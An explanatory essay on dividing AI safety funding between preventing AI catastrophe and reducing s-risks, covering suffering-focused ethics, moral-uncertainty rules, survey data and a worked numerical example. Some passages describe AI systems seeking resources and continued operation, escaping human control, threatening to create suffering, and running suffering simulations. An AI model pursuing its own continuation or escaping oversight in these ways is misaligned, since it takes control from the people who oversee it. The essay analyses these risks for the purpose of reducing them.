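# Dividing effort between preventing AI catastrophe and reducing s-risks under moral uncertainty

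## The decision: two kinds of AI safety work and two views of suffering

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Suppose a funder has a fixed budget for this work and wants to do as much good as possible. Some projects would make an AI catastrophe less likely. Others would hardly change the odds of a catastrophe but would make one less bad, mainly by lowering the chance that it involves suffering on a vast scale. The right split depends partly on facts about AI that nobody knows well. It also depends on whether happiness and suffering count equally or suffering counts for much more, an ethical question that many people remain unsure about even after thinking hard about it.

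### AI catastrophe and s-risk

An AI catastrophe is an outcome in which advanced AI causes human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future. An AI system could cause one without being hostile. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that a system may act to secure extra resources, continued operation and freedom of action because these can help it complete its task, even though none of them is its final goal. Whether a system does this depends on its design and the constraints on it.

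An s-risk, short for suffering risk, is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond anything that has existed so far. The Foundational Research Institute's *S-risks* (2017), an introductory talk, compares s-risks with extinction by scope (how many individuals an outcome affects) and severity (how bad it is for each of them). Extinction affects every later human generation and removes whatever would have been valuable in their lives. An s-risk could affect far more beings, and it brings misery as well as the loss of something good. Many s-risk scenarios involve digital minds, meaning computer programs that can feel. DiGiovanni acknowledges in *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* that it is controversial whether such minds are possible.

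In most of the AI catastrophes that people imagine, humans die out and the AI pursues a goal unrelated to anyone's feelings, leaving few or no suffering minds behind. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) contrasts extinction, which ends experience, with s-risks, which fill the future with terrible experience. But an AI that is indifferent to suffering could still cause it. The Foundational Research Institute gives the example of an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It might run detailed simulations of living creatures to learn more about its task, or create worker programs that learn from pain much as people learn to avoid a hot plate.

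Some s-risks arise in futures where AI does roughly what people want. Factory farming is the usual precedent. It gives people cheap meat, and DiGiovanni cites an increase from at least 10 billion land animals killed a year in 1970 to about 70 billion in 2020. An obedient AI could serve a civilization that treats digital workers the same way. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes a small-scale case in which an imagined company, OpenMind, makes an artificial mind named Emma suffer, partly because it has to check that she will stay aligned (keep to the goals her makers intend) when she suffers in use. Her suffering alone is not an s-risk, but the suffering of trillions of minds in her position would be.

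People disagree about how likely s-risks are. The Foundational Research Institute argued that they are not much less likely than extinction from AI. *'S-risks'*, a profile by the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, contains the guess that they are much less likely than extinction. Part of the gap comes from definitions, because the lower guess covers only outcomes worse than extinction. 80,000 Hours accepts that a populous future might hold vastly more suffering than the past simply because so many individuals would live in it. Under the definition used here, such a future would count as an s-risk that had come true, even if most of its inhabitants were happy.

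### Prevention, mitigation and hybrid work

Prevention is work that lowers the probability of an AI catastrophe, such as training models to defer to people. In *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk*, Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) gave several language models further training on one of three "constitutions", written descriptions of the character a model should have. One described a virtuous agent, another a subordinate agent, and the last a generic helpful and harmless one. They then measured how readily the models endorsed or adopted behaviors that would endanger humanity if a far more powerful system had them. Training for subordination to human authorities substantially reduced this tendency, but it also made it easier for users to push the models into other kinds of unsafe behavior. The dispositions that made the models safer also conflicted with those that would be good for an AI's own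 well-being. If AI systems have any well-being, which is an open question, some prevention work may therefore increase suffering.

Mitigation is work that lowers the chance that an AI failure involves vast suffering, without making failure itself less likely. In a toy example from the Foundational Research Institute, a guarantee that any superintelligent AI shuts down after 1,000 years would do little to save humanity from extinction, but it would stop suffering from going on for millions of years. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) describes research on "safe Pareto improvements", which are changes to the way AI systems bargain that leave every party at least as well off as before. If two powerful systems had escaped human control, one might threaten to create suffering because the other would hate it. A change that redirected such threats toward something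 harmless would not give humans back their control, but it could still prevent the worst part of the disaster.

Hybrid work makes both catastrophe and the failures that would cause the most suffering less likely. DiGiovanni lists coordination between AI laboratories, and security within them, among the more robust ways to reduce s-risks. Both plausibly help prevent catastrophe too. Laboratories that coordinate have less reason to rush out a system they do not understand, and good security keeps a powerful model away from thieves, including any who would use it for cruelty.

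DiGiovanni doubts that alignment work reliably reduces s-risks, so prevention work may not all be hybrid. Alignment work would make an uncontrolled AI less likely, which helps. But it could also give a malevolent person a powerful tool, or produce a "near miss", an AI with almost the right values whose error is worse than simple indifference would be. In a harmless precedent at OpenAI, researchers meant to train a language model to avoid outputs that people rated badly, but a bug trained it to produce the worst-rated outputs instead.

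The two fields also differ in size. 80,000 Hours counts fewer than 50 people who work explicitly on s-risks, and its *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* puts the number in AI alignment and control at about 1,000. A small field may still have cheap opportunities that nobody has taken, but it could also be small because good projects are hard to find. Headcount alone is therefore not enough to decide where the next dollar should go.

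### A choice that separates the two views

In one possible future, an enormous population lives for a very long time, and 99 percent of the lives are happy while 1 percent are miserable. In another, nobody exists. Which future is better?

On a symmetric view, a unit of happiness counts as much as a unit of suffering. Suppose for simplicity that each happy life contains one unit of happiness and each miserable life one unit of suffering. Every hundred lives then contribute 99 units of good and 1 of bad, a balance of plus 98, so the populated future is far better than the empty one. Someone who holds this view still thinks the misery is bad and would make sacrifices to remove it, but does not think it cancels out the happiness.

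On a suffering-focused view, suffering has much more weight than happiness, or all the weight. If a unit of suffering counts *w* times as much as a unit of happiness, the balance for each hundred lives is 99 − *w*. It turns negative once *w* is greater than 99, and from there on the empty future is better. The threshold also depends on how bad the miserable lives are. If each contains ten units of suffering, the balance is 99 − 10*w*, and a weight of 10 is enough to make it negative. On the versions that give happiness no weight at all, the empty future wins whatever the proportions. (To rank an empty future higher is not to endorse bringing it about, which nearly everyone, whatever their view of suffering, has strong reasons to oppose.)

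The disagreement affects which projects the funder should support. If a catastrophe would leave an empty universe and its absence would lead to the mixed future, prevention is enormously valuable on the symmetric view and may be harmful on a strongly suffering-focused one. The Center for Reducing Suffering repeats the comparison that avoiding extinction alone is like buying more tickets in a lottery that has s-risks among its outcomes, whereas reducing s-risks raises the average value of each ticket. But the comparison omits that many AI catastrophes would not leave an empty universe, because a machine that had displaced humanity might create suffering minds. That gives people with suffering-focused views a reason to care about prevention too.

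### Uncertainty about facts and about morality

The funder faces empirical uncertainty about matters of fact, such as how likely an AI is to escape human control and how much a research grant would change that. The funder also faces moral uncertainty about questions of value, such as how many happy lives it takes to make up for a miserable one. Someone who knew every fact about the future could still be unsure how to answer that question.

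MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, show how similar the two can seem to the person deciding. In their first case, a doctor, Susan, does not know which of two equally likely conditions her patient has. Each of two drugs would completely cure one condition but kill a patient who had the other. A third drug would almost completely cure either. Giving anything but the third drug seems reckless, even though Susan knows that one of the others would work better for the patient's actual condition.

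Their second case removes the factual doubt. Susan has one vial of medicine and two dying patients, a woman named Anne and a chimpanzee named Charlotte. She can give it all to Anne, who would reach a welfare level of 50, give it all to Charlotte, who would reach 100, or split it so that each reaches 49. Susan knows all this, but she does not know whether a chimpanzee's welfare matters as much as a human's or not at all, and she finds the two equally likely.

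A credence is the probability that a person assigns to a claim, such as the claim that a moral theory is correct. Susan's credence in each theory is 50 percent. Choiceworthiness is how strong the reasons for an option are according to a given moral theory. If only human welfare counts, giving everything to Anne scores 50, splitting scores 49 and giving everything to Charlotte scores 0. If both patients count equally, the same options score 50, 98 and 100. Splitting is a close second on both theories, while each of the alternatives is a serious wrong on one of them.

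The funder's problem has the same form, with a budget in place of the vial. There are several rules for solving it.

Maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) means choosing the option with the highest average choiceworthiness across moral theories, with each theory weighted by one's credence in it. For Susan, the average is 50 for giving all the medicine to Anne, 50 for giving it all to Charlotte and 73.5 for splitting it, so she splits it.

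Under the moral parliament rule, the funder imagines that each moral theory has delegates in proportion to the funder's credence in it, so a theory with 30 percent of the credence gets 30 percent of the seats. The funder then adopts the allocation the delegates would settle on by bargaining and voting.

Under worldview diversification, a funder gives significant resources to each of several sets of moral and empirical assumptions it finds plausible. It spends each share on the projects that look best under those assumptions.

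### Does moral uncertainty matter at all?

Some philosophers reject weighing moral theories by credence. Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, argues that what people should do usually depends on the moral truth and on their beliefs about ordinary facts, and hardly ever on their moral credences. Her main argument concerns blame. If moral credences settled what people should do, someone certain of a false moral view should act on it, and would be blameless for doing so. Harman thinks such a person can be fully to blame. One of her cases is Bob, who has taught his son to drive and promised to teach his daughter Sue. After listening to some speeches, he becomes 10 percent confident that teaching a woman to drive is a grave wrong. If the wrong is grave enough, weighing theories by credence would require him to break his promise. Harman thinks he should teach Sue anyway, and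 that Sue could rightly resent him if he refused.

Weatherson (2014), in *Running Risks Morally*, reaches a similar position by distinguishing factual risk from moral risk. Carla is baking a cake and is fairly sure that an unmarked bottle holds syrup, but it might hold arsenic. It would be wrong for her to use it. Martha knows exactly what a steak dinner involves and is nearly certain that eating meat is permissible, which the example assumes is true. Weatherson holds that she does nothing wrong by ordering the steak. If she avoided it only as a hedge, she would be acting out of concern for rightness as such, whereas a good person cares about what makes acts right or wrong.

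Sepielli (2017), in *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting*, replies that "act on the correct theory" does not guide someone who doesn't know which theory is correct. Such a person cannot simply choose the act with the strongest reasons behind it. They can only choose what looks like the best try, and they need some way to tell better tries from worse ones. On Bob, Sepielli answers that the relevant probabilities are those the moral claims deserve, which may be quite different from Bob's confidence in them, and he puts the probability of the claim about women at roughly zero. Likewise, the funder should not move millions of dollars because of a credence picked up from a persuasive speech or a circle of friends.

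The funder does not need to settle whether Harman and Weatherson are right about blame, and this reply does not show that they are wrong. The funder still has to allocate the money. Backing a single favorite theory is also a procedure for doing so, but it ignores how much might be at stake if another theory is correct. The funder also has no safe option like Martha's tofu. Weatherson says that he is not arguing about public policy, where a legislator who bans meat takes a different kind of moral risk. The funder is in much the same position as the legislator, because giving too little to prevention could be a grave mistake on one view, and giving too little to mitigation could be one on another.

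Another difficulty is that the funder may be unsure which rule to use, then unsure how to handle that doubt, and so on. MacAskill and colleagues reply that no human is actually uncertain at every level, so the series stops somewhere. In practice, the funder can apply more than one rule and see how much the answers differ.

### The steps in order

1. State the moral theories that deserve consideration and assign a credence to each.
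2. Estimate what extra money for prevention, mitigation and hybrid work would achieve, and value those results on each theory separately.
3. Apply a rule for moral uncertainty. MEC also needs an intertheoretic comparison, a judgement of how large a difference in value on one theory is next to a difference on another. A moral parliament needs an assumption about what happens if the delegates reach no deal, and worldview diversification needs a decision about how large each share should be.
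4. Change the doubtful inputs one at a time, see how far the split moves, and revise it where a small change in an input would overturn the result.

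## Choosing the moral theories and assigning credences

A moral theory can guide the funder only if it ranks the outcomes the money might bring about. "Suffering matters most" is too vague to do this, because people who accept it disagree about whether a future with 99 happy lives for every miserable one is better than a future with no one in it.

### Forms of suffering-focused view

In *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), Ord distinguishes four forms of negative utilitarianism. Negative utilitarians hold that the right act is the one with the best outcome, and that suffering counts for more than happiness in judging outcomes. The table compares the four forms with two other views. *H* is the total happiness in an outcome, *S* is the total suffering, and *k* is the number of units of happiness needed to offset one unit of suffering (the weight *w* in the earlier example).

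| Theory | How it ranks outcomes | Fits *H* − *kS*? |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | Happiness and suffering count equally | Yes, with *k* = 1 |
| Weak negative utilitarianism | Both count, but suffering counts more | Yes, with *k* above 1, if the exchange rate is constant |
| Lexical threshold | Beyond some amount of suffering, no amount of happiness can make up for it | No |
| Lexical | No amount of happiness can make up for any suffering, but happiness breaks ties | No |
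| Absolute | Only suffering counts | No, but −*S* is enough |
| Neutral about new people | Creating happy people adds little or no value | No, because it matters who would exist anyway |

No value of *k* can represent the lexical view. If *k* were a million, a million and one units of happiness would outweigh one unit of suffering, but on the lexical view, no amount could. (Lexical views are also hard to handle with rules that average across theories.) The weak view approaches the absolute view as *k* grows without limit, because dividing *H* − *kS* by *k* leaves every ranking unchanged and gives *H*/*k* − *S*, in which the happiness term shrinks toward zero.

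People can also reach a focus on suffering by doubting that it is good to create happy people. *The intuition of neutrality and consequentialist thinking* discusses a case from the philosopher John Broome, in which a couple stay childless because they think their own lives will go better that way. Many people see nothing wrong with this, and don't think the happiness a child would have had gave the couple even a slight moral reason to have one. Yet most would see a strong reason against having a child who would be miserable.

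This view is hard to state consistently. If creating a child with a good life and creating the same child with a better life are each exactly as good as creating nobody, then the two lives should be equally good, which they are not. A funder who finds the view attractive can give new happiness a small weight instead of none.

A symmetric theory also has to specify how value grows with population. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett 2025), MacAskill described a flourishing society that stays within the solar system for five billion years. If value rises in proportion to the number of happy people, this society achieves a negligible fraction of what is possible, because civilization could reach roughly 10²² stars. On the same theory, a 90 percent chance of extinction and a 10 percent chance of a society 20 times the size would be better,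 because the expected value is twice as high. MacAskill finds that hard to accept, but thinks theories on which extra people add less and less value have serious problems too.

### What the weight compares

Ord doubts that weak negative utilitarianism is coherent, because happiness and suffering have no natural common unit. If the unit is moral importance, a unit of suffering matters as much as a unit of happiness by definition, and the view becomes the same as symmetric utilitarianism. The other unit Ord considers is the contribution to a person's well-being, which leads to a different objection, discussed below.

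Magnus Vinding's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"* (Center for Reducing Suffering, 2022) proposes felt intensity as the common scale for suffering and happiness. On that scale, suffering could be worse than equally intense happiness is good. The critique adds that the symmetric view also needs a common scale, since "suffering matters as much as happiness" means nothing until someone specifies how much of each. That seems right, so the problem of units applies equally to both views.

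A short video by Benthamite, a contributor to the EA Forum, offers a more concrete definition. One unit of happiness is the happiness of the happiest brain that a fixed number of particles could form, and one unit of suffering is the suffering of the brain with the most suffering that the same particles could form. Nobody can build or measure such brains, but the definition gives *k* a meaning, and it suits decisions about a distant future in which people or machines may design minds. With *k* = 100, it takes a hundred of the best possible brains to make up for one of the worst, but this ratio need not apply to ordinary pleasures and pains.

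### Downside-focused and upside-focused views

Lukas Gloor, who writes about s-risks, sorts moral views by what they recommend in practice. Given what people know about the world, a downside-focused view mainly recommends making bad outcomes less likely. An upside-focused view recommends putting more effort into securing very good outcomes.

Whether a theory is upside-focused or downside-focused therefore depends on forecasts as well as values. Classical utilitarianism, the standard symmetric theory, is upside-focused if a long future would probably contain much more happiness than suffering. It would be downside-focused if the future looked bleak and trying to fill it with happiness seemed hopeless.

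Gloor roughly estimates that a view is clearly downside-focused if it treats reducing extreme suffering as 100 or perhaps 1,000 times as important as creating optimized happiness, meaning the best experiences that advanced technology could produce. He puts his own cut-off at very roughly 100 and gives the higher figure to be cautious. Below that range, whether a view is downside-focused depends on its details and on how good the future will be. For example, if 10 lives in every 100 were miserable, and each life held one unit of happiness or suffering, weighting suffering just over 9 times as heavily as happiness would make the future bad on balance.

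One commenter told Gloor that the category was unhelpful. The commenter took Gloor's scheme to group a lexical negative utilitarian with a very weak negative utilitarian, and a classical utilitarian with someone who thinks any happiness outweighs all suffering. Yet the very weak negative utilitarian and the classical utilitarian would agree about nearly everything, and each has little in common with the person they are grouped with.

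Gloor answered that very weak negative utilitarianism counts as an upside-focused view, because the classification already takes the facts into account. He thinks most moral views recommend one of two broad sets of projects for influencing the long-term future.

Gloor defends the label "downside-focused" well, but the commenter's worry is a good reason to keep it out of this first step, because it describes a conclusion about what to fund. The funder should write down values here and leave forecasts for the next step, where they can change without anyone's ethics changing.

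### Arguments for and against the asymmetry

Ord argues against the absolute view by imagining a utopia with no suffering that is about to lose nearly all its happiness, leaving its people with muzak and potatoes. On the absolute view, this loss does not matter. Ord then supposes that one inhabitant will prick a thumb on a rose thorn. The lexical view requires giving up the whole utopia to prevent the prick, even though this would leave everyone worse off, including the person who would have been pricked.

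The Center for Reducing Suffering objects that these stories begin with a paradise and then remove it, which leads readers to imagine disappointment even though the example rules it out. It suggests starting from an empty world and choosing whether to create blissful beings or untroubled ones who miss nothing. Choosing the untroubled beings then no longer seems callous, but it may still seem the worse choice. Anyone who thinks so, even slightly, is giving happiness some value of its own.

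The lexical threshold view can ignore pinpricks, so Ord attacks it with a chain of small steps:

1. A million people in agony is only finitely many times as bad as a million people in very slightly milder agony.
2. The same holds for each further step down, until the million people have only a pinprick each, and then for each reduction in their number until one person is left.
3. The million people in agony are therefore only finitely many times as bad as one pinprick.
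4. Some amount of happiness, perhaps a happy year, can make up for one pinprick.
5. If happiness can keep growing, enough of it can make up for the million people in agony.

A defender of a lexical view who accepts that happiness can keep growing has to find a step where a barely noticeable change makes things infinitely worse. The Center for Reducing Suffering replies that this argument assumes badness adds up like ordinary numbers, which lexical views deny. Someone can hold that no number of pinpricks is as bad as torture without calling torture infinitely bad or naming a sharp threshold. This makes the view consistent, but it leaves the funder with no formula for deciding how much risk of torture to accept for other goals.

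Ord's main argument against negative utilitarianism applies to every form of it. Suppose everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering in return for 10 units of happiness, measured by what each contributes to their well-being. If suffering counts ten times as much as happiness, the trade scores 10 − 50 = −40, so it is wrong under the theory even though it benefits everyone.

The Center for Reducing Suffering answers that many everyday trades, such as going to the gym, mostly prevent other suffering. It also argues that suffering may reduce well-being more than equally intense happiness raises it, in which case a trade that looks good when measured by intensity may benefit nobody. That is plausible if suffering gets only modestly more weight. But if a weight of 100 applied at every intensity, nobody would gain by accepting a minute of mild discomfort for an hour and a half of equally intense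 pleasure. That is hard to believe, though the same claim about torture is much easier to accept, so a weight of 100 is best reserved for experiences near the extremes.

The philosopher R. N. Smart raised an older objection, that a negative utilitarian should want to destroy the world. The Center for Reducing Suffering disputes that this follows in practice, and points out that many defenders of the asymmetry also accept rules against killing. The funder can accept such rules whichever theory of value is correct.

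On the other hand, the symmetric view implies that creating any amount of extreme suffering would be good if it made enough very happy people even happier. Many people find that appalling. The weak form, with its weight of 100, has the same implication but requires more happy people. The absolute and lexical views avoid this implication entirely, and the lexical threshold view avoids it once the suffering passes the threshold, so people who find this argument decisive should not be satisfied with the weak form.

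The philosopher Karl Popper gave another reason, that "human suffering makes a direct moral appeal" while nothing similar calls on us to increase the happiness of someone who is doing well. Ord suspects that this intuition is about helping the worse off. He tests this by asking whether we would rather spare a very fortunate person some minor suffering or give some happiness to someone whose life is wretched. The Center for Reducing Suffering instead asks whether we would rather prevent extreme suffering for a person who is otherwise very well off or give wretched people pleasures that do nothing to relieve their misery. It expects most people to prevent the suffering. If so, concern for the worse off cannot fully explain the intuition, although this example also makes the suffering extreme and doesn't say how large the pleasures are.

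Both sides also appeal to evolution. The worst pains seem much stronger than the best pleasures, but a defender of symmetry can explain this without supposing that suffering matters more. A fatal injury deprives an animal of all its future offspring, while a single mating produces only a few. Gloor mentions a related explanation, that selection pressure was stronger against animals giving themselves endless pleasure than against their giving themselves endless pain. If that is why great happiness is rare, technology might one day produce happiness as intense as the worst suffering.

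Gloor also gives an evolutionary reason to distrust people's positive judgements about their lives. Natural selection would be unlikely to favor creatures that readily concluded their lives were not worth living, so people may say that life is good even when their experiences are mostly bad. Each explanation weakens a piece of evidence, but the funder cannot determine *k* from either. Both are also compatible with suffering being worse by its nature, which no change in biology would alter.

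### What surveys can add

Someone still unsure after considering these arguments may want to know what other people think. In the most relevant experiments in *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) asked Americans recruited online what share of a population would have to be happy for its existence to be better than its nonexistence.

In the first experiment, some of the 474 participants imagined a world of 1,000 people. Each person was either extremely happy, with experiences like falling in love, or extremely unhappy, with experiences like torture. On average, participants required about 76 percent of the people to be happy, or roughly three happy people for each unhappy one. Others imagined lives that mixed both kinds of experience, and required people to be happy about 75 percent of the time.

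Torture may simply be more intense than falling in love. A second experiment, with 356 participants, therefore used a scale from −100 (the worst suffering imaginable) to +100 (the best bliss imaginable), where −1 and +1 were very mild. Each participant considered one of four combinations.

| Happiness | Suffering | Average share of happy people required | Happy people per unhappy person |
|---|---|---|---|
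| Extreme | Extreme | 72% | 2.6 |
| Mild | Extreme | 82% | 4.5 |
| Mild | Mild | 65% | 1.8 |
| Extreme | Mild | 62% | 1.6 |

These answers cannot be read as values of *k*. Suppose "mild" means 1 on the scale and "extreme" means 100. People who accept 4.5 mildly happy people for each extremely unhappy one are trading 4.5 units of happiness for 100 units of suffering, which implies a *k* of less than one twentieth. People who require 1.6 extremely happy people for each mildly unhappy one are trading 160 units for 1, which implies a *k* of about 160. The participants took intensity into account, but their answers varied far less than the intensities did.

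In the best test of the asymmetry itself, Caviola and colleagues told 278 participants that the happiness and suffering were mild and exactly equal in intensity, and that the people experiencing them would regard an hour of each as neutral overall. Participants still required about 62 percent of people to be happy, or 60 percent of the time within a life, which is about 1.5 times as much happiness as suffering. But the most common answer was 51 percent, and 37 percent of participants answered 50 or 51, which is what a symmetric view implies.

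The asymmetry disappeared when participants were asked about adding one person to a world of a million people in a neutral state. On a seven-point scale with 4 as the midpoint, 157 participants rated adding an extremely happy person at 5.06 and adding an extremely unhappy person at 3.08, almost equally far from the midpoint. This result counts against the idea that most people are neutral about creating happy lives.

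Small changes in wording greatly affect people's answers, though. In one of the team's pilot studies, participants could push a button to create a world containing 10 people who generally suffer, and said how many generally happy people it would have to contain before they would push it. The median answer was 1,000, a ratio of 100 to 1. In an earlier pilot, the psychologists Rozin and Royzman asked 14 people whether they would give one person a minute of intense pain so that others could have a minute of similarly intense pleasure. All but one said no number of beneficiaries would be enough. Answers to questions about pushing a button reflect people's reluctance to cause harm as well as how good or bad they think the resulting world is.

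The Unjournal, which reviews published studies, commissioned two evaluations of the research, which Reinstein summarizes. One evaluator, Stijn Bruers, suspects the survey wording produced the asymmetry. The researchers asked when a world becomes "overall positive", and people may want a clear margin before they say so. They might want an equally clear margin of suffering before calling a world "overall negative", but the researchers did not ask about that. The other evaluator objected that an average of conflicting moral positions may match nobody's view. Reinstein looked for follow-up studies and found none.

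The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* presents the same research as support for the Center's own priorities. The surveys suggest that many people give suffering somewhat more weight than happiness. But the typical ratios, between 1.5 and 5, are far below Gloor's cut-off of 100, and someone with a *k* of 3 would agree with the symmetric view about most largely happy futures.

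Expert opinion is also hard to use for assigning credences. Ord wrote that no mainstream philosopher had ever supported negative utilitarianism. Knutsson (2016) faulted him for not pointing readers to publications that challenge his claims, and has listed several academics who describe their own views as negative utilitarian or close to it, including Bykvist, who co-wrote *Moral Uncertainty*. The list refutes Ord's claim but doesn't show what proportion of philosophers hold such views.

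### The Existential Choices debate

The EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism, held an *Existential Choices Debate Week* from March 17 to 23, 2025. Users marked on a line how strongly they agreed or disagreed that extra work on reducing the chance of "our" extinction does more good than extra work on improving the futures in which "we" survive.

The statement that voters considered differs from the choice between prevention and mitigation because of its definitions, though the two sound similar. *Announcing* (Tremlett, 2025) explained that "our" referred to all intelligent life that originates on Earth, so it would not count as extinction if AI systems killed every human and went on to live good lives. Reducing s-risks counted as improving the future. So did much of the work that counts as prevention here, since an AI can take control from humans without ending intelligent life.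 Voters also had to consider how much difference additional work could make. The statement did not cover how they weighed happiness against suffering.

Voters' explanations show that many different beliefs could lead to the same vote. In *Discussion Thread* (Tremlett, 2025), one user argued against prioritizing extinction prevention because they were a negative utilitarian, another because the far future looked bad on its current course, and another because they saw no value in ensuring that future beings exist for their own sake. One voter agreed with the statement mostly because they doubted that anyone can improve the long-term future. Another openly ignored the definition of "our".

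Even well-informed participants interpreted the question differently. In the Tremlett discussion, one put the chance of extinction this century, as the debate defined it, at much less than 1 percent, because he or she thought AI systems would probably survive. Another put it at about 90 percent unless the development of superintelligent AI is halted globally, because he thought such systems would probably not matter morally. The funder therefore cannot infer from the vote count what share of the community holds a suffering-focused view.

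### Errors in assigning credences

Even a perfect poll of the forum would be weak evidence about ethics. Its users chose to join the same movement, and many have read the same essays. If a hundred people adopt a view after reading one persuasive argument, the funder still has only one argument to assess. As Sepielli's reply about Bob suggested, the credence a claim deserves is what matters, and the claim's popularity among one's friends adds little to that credence.

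Another error is to count one view several times. Suppose a funder finds the symmetric view and the suffering-focused family equally plausible, but lists the symmetric view alongside Ord's four forms and gives each of the five theories 20 percent. Suffering-focused views then have 80 percent of the credence instead of 50, without any new argument for them. To avoid this, the funder can assign a credence to each family first and then divide it among the members. If the funder follows only the most probable theory, however, dividing a family can give it too little weight, because each member may end up less probable than a rival theory. The funder can treat variants as one theory if they assign nearly the same values to the available options.

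Pessimism about the future can also be mistaken for a moral view. Ord describes "strong practically-negative utilitarianism", which combines the symmetric view with a belief that most human lives contain more suffering than happiness. Someone who holds this position may sound like a negative utilitarian, but would change their mind if they learned that most lives were happy. If a funder raises their credence in suffering-focused ethics because the future looks grim, and then uses the same forecast to estimate what each project achieves, they count the forecast twice.

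### The two theories in the worked example

The following sections share an example that uses two moral theories. Their credences are invented for illustration, and the evidence above does not show that these particular values are correct.

| Theory | Value of an outcome | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | *H* − *S* | 70% |
| Suffering-focused | *H* − 100*S* | 30% |

Both theories count new people as well as existing ones, and both treat value as proportional to the number of lives. The units are the best and worst experiences that the same physical resources could support. A weight of 100 matches the lower end of Gloor's estimate. It is also just enough to make the theories disagree about the earlier example of a future in which 99 percent of lives are happy. The suffering-focused theory values that future at −1 for every hundred lives.

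Dividing all of a theory's values by the same positive number does not change its rankings. The suffering-focused theory could equally well be written as *H*/100 − *S*, which makes a unit of suffering as bad as it is on the symmetric theory and a unit of happiness a hundredth as good. The choice between the two versions doesn't matter to someone certain of the theory, but it can matter a lot to someone who averages it with another.

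## Estimating what each kind of work achieves under each theory

The funder can compare projects by estimating how the future with extra work on a risk differs from the future without it, as Rozendal (2019) points out in *Uncertainty about the expected moral value of the long-term future*, a master's thesis in philosophy. Whatever would happen either way cancels out, so the funder does not have to work out how good the future will be.

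To estimate what the money achieves under a single theory, the funder multiplies the value that theory gives each possible outcome by how much the money would change the outcome's probability, then adds up the results.

### The worked example

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. They keep the arithmetic simple, and none of them is a forecast.

The future can go one of three ways. In the good future, people keep control of AI and a large civilization flourishes, though some of its members suffer. In an empty catastrophe, AI destroys human civilization and leaves no sentient beings. In a suffering catastrophe, AI takes control and creates vast suffering, with no happiness to offset it.

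| Outcome | Happiness (*H*) | Suffering (*S*) | Baseline chance | Symmetric value (*H* − *S*) | Suffering-focused value (*H*/100 − *S*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good future | 100 | 1 | 80% | 99 | 0 |
| Empty catastrophe | 0 | 0 | 19% | 0 | 0 |
| Suffering catastrophe | 0 | 100 | 1% | −100 | −100 |

The last column assumes a scale factor of 1, meaning that a unit of suffering is as bad on the suffering-focused theory as on the symmetric theory. The good future has slightly more happiness than the earlier example with 99 happy lives for each miserable one, just enough to raise its value on the suffering-focused theory to zero. Someone certain of that theory would be indifferent between the good future and an empty universe.

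Suppose spending the whole budget on prevention raises the chance of the good future by 1 percentage point. The two catastrophes become less likely in proportion to their original chances, so the chance of the empty catastrophe falls by 0.95 points and that of the suffering catastrophe by 0.05. If the funder spends the whole budget on mitigation instead, 0.2 points move from the suffering catastrophe to the empty one, and the total chance of catastrophe stays at 20 percent.

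| Outcome | No extra work | Prevention | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good future | 80% | 81% | 80% |
| Empty catastrophe | 19% | 18.05% | 19.2% |
| Suffering catastrophe | 1% | 0.95% | 0.8% |

The empty catastrophe is worth zero on both theories, so changes in its probability drop out of the sums:

- Prevention on the symmetric theory: 0.01 × 99 + 0.0005 × 100 = 0.99 + 0.05 = 1.04.
- Prevention on the suffering-focused theory: 0.01 × 0 + 0.0005 × 100 = 0.05.
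- Mitigation on either theory: 0.002 × 100 = 0.20.

| Whole budget spent on | Symmetric | Suffering-focused |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | 1.04 | 0.05 |
| Mitigation | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Prevention does about five times as much good as mitigation on the symmetric theory, but only a quarter as much on the suffering-focused theory. Both projects do good on both theories, so the theories differ only on which is better.

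Under the symmetric theory, nearly all of prevention's value comes from making the good future more likely, which is worth nothing under the suffering-focused theory. Even if mitigation removed the entire 1 percent chance of a suffering catastrophe, it would be worth 1.00 under the symmetric theory, slightly less than prevention's 1.04.

The funder can score hybrid work in the same way. Each percentage point of probability that a project moves from the empty catastrophe to the good future is worth 0.99 under the symmetric theory and 0 under the suffering-focused one. Each point that it moves from the suffering catastrophe to the empty catastrophe is worth 1 under both theories.

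### How much the weight on suffering matters

If the weight on suffering is *k* instead of 100, prevention is worth 0.01 × (100/*k* − 1) + 0.05, while mitigation is still worth 0.20.

| Weight on suffering (*k*) | Value of prevention | Better project |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.04 | Prevention |
| 3 | 0.37 | Prevention |
| 6.25 | 0.20 | Equal |
| 100 | 0.05 | Mitigation |
| Happiness has no weight | 0.04 | Mitigation |

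The ranking changes at a weight of 6.25, far below Gloor's rough cut-off of 100. The threshold is this low because the example assumes that mitigation removes a fifth of the chance of a suffering catastrophe, while prevention removes a twentieth of the chance of each kind of catastrophe. If mitigation also removed just a twentieth, it would be worth 0.05, and the ranking would not change until the weight reached 100. A funder who is unsure whether suffering counts 10 times or 50 times as much as happiness may therefore learn more from studying what mitigation projects achieve than from further moral philosophy.

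In the last row, prevention is still worth something to a person who gives happiness no weight, even though it makes a future with some suffering more likely. In the example, one AI catastrophe in 20 is a suffering catastrophe with 100 units of suffering, so an average catastrophe contains 5 units, compared with only 1 in the good future.

### Why AI differs from other extinction risks

That result depends on some AI catastrophes involving suffering. If they all led to futures without sentient life, prevention would be worth zero on the example's suffering-focused theory, and slightly less than zero to someone who gave happiness no weight.

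Gloor argues that AI differs from other extinction risks in how it affects s-risks. A pandemic or nuclear war that killed everyone would also end the technological progress that could one day spread suffering through space. A superintelligent AI that displaced humanity would probably develop technology as far as it could and colonize space, because more resources would help it reach almost any goal. Failing to prevent an AI catastrophe therefore often means failing to prevent an s-risk too.

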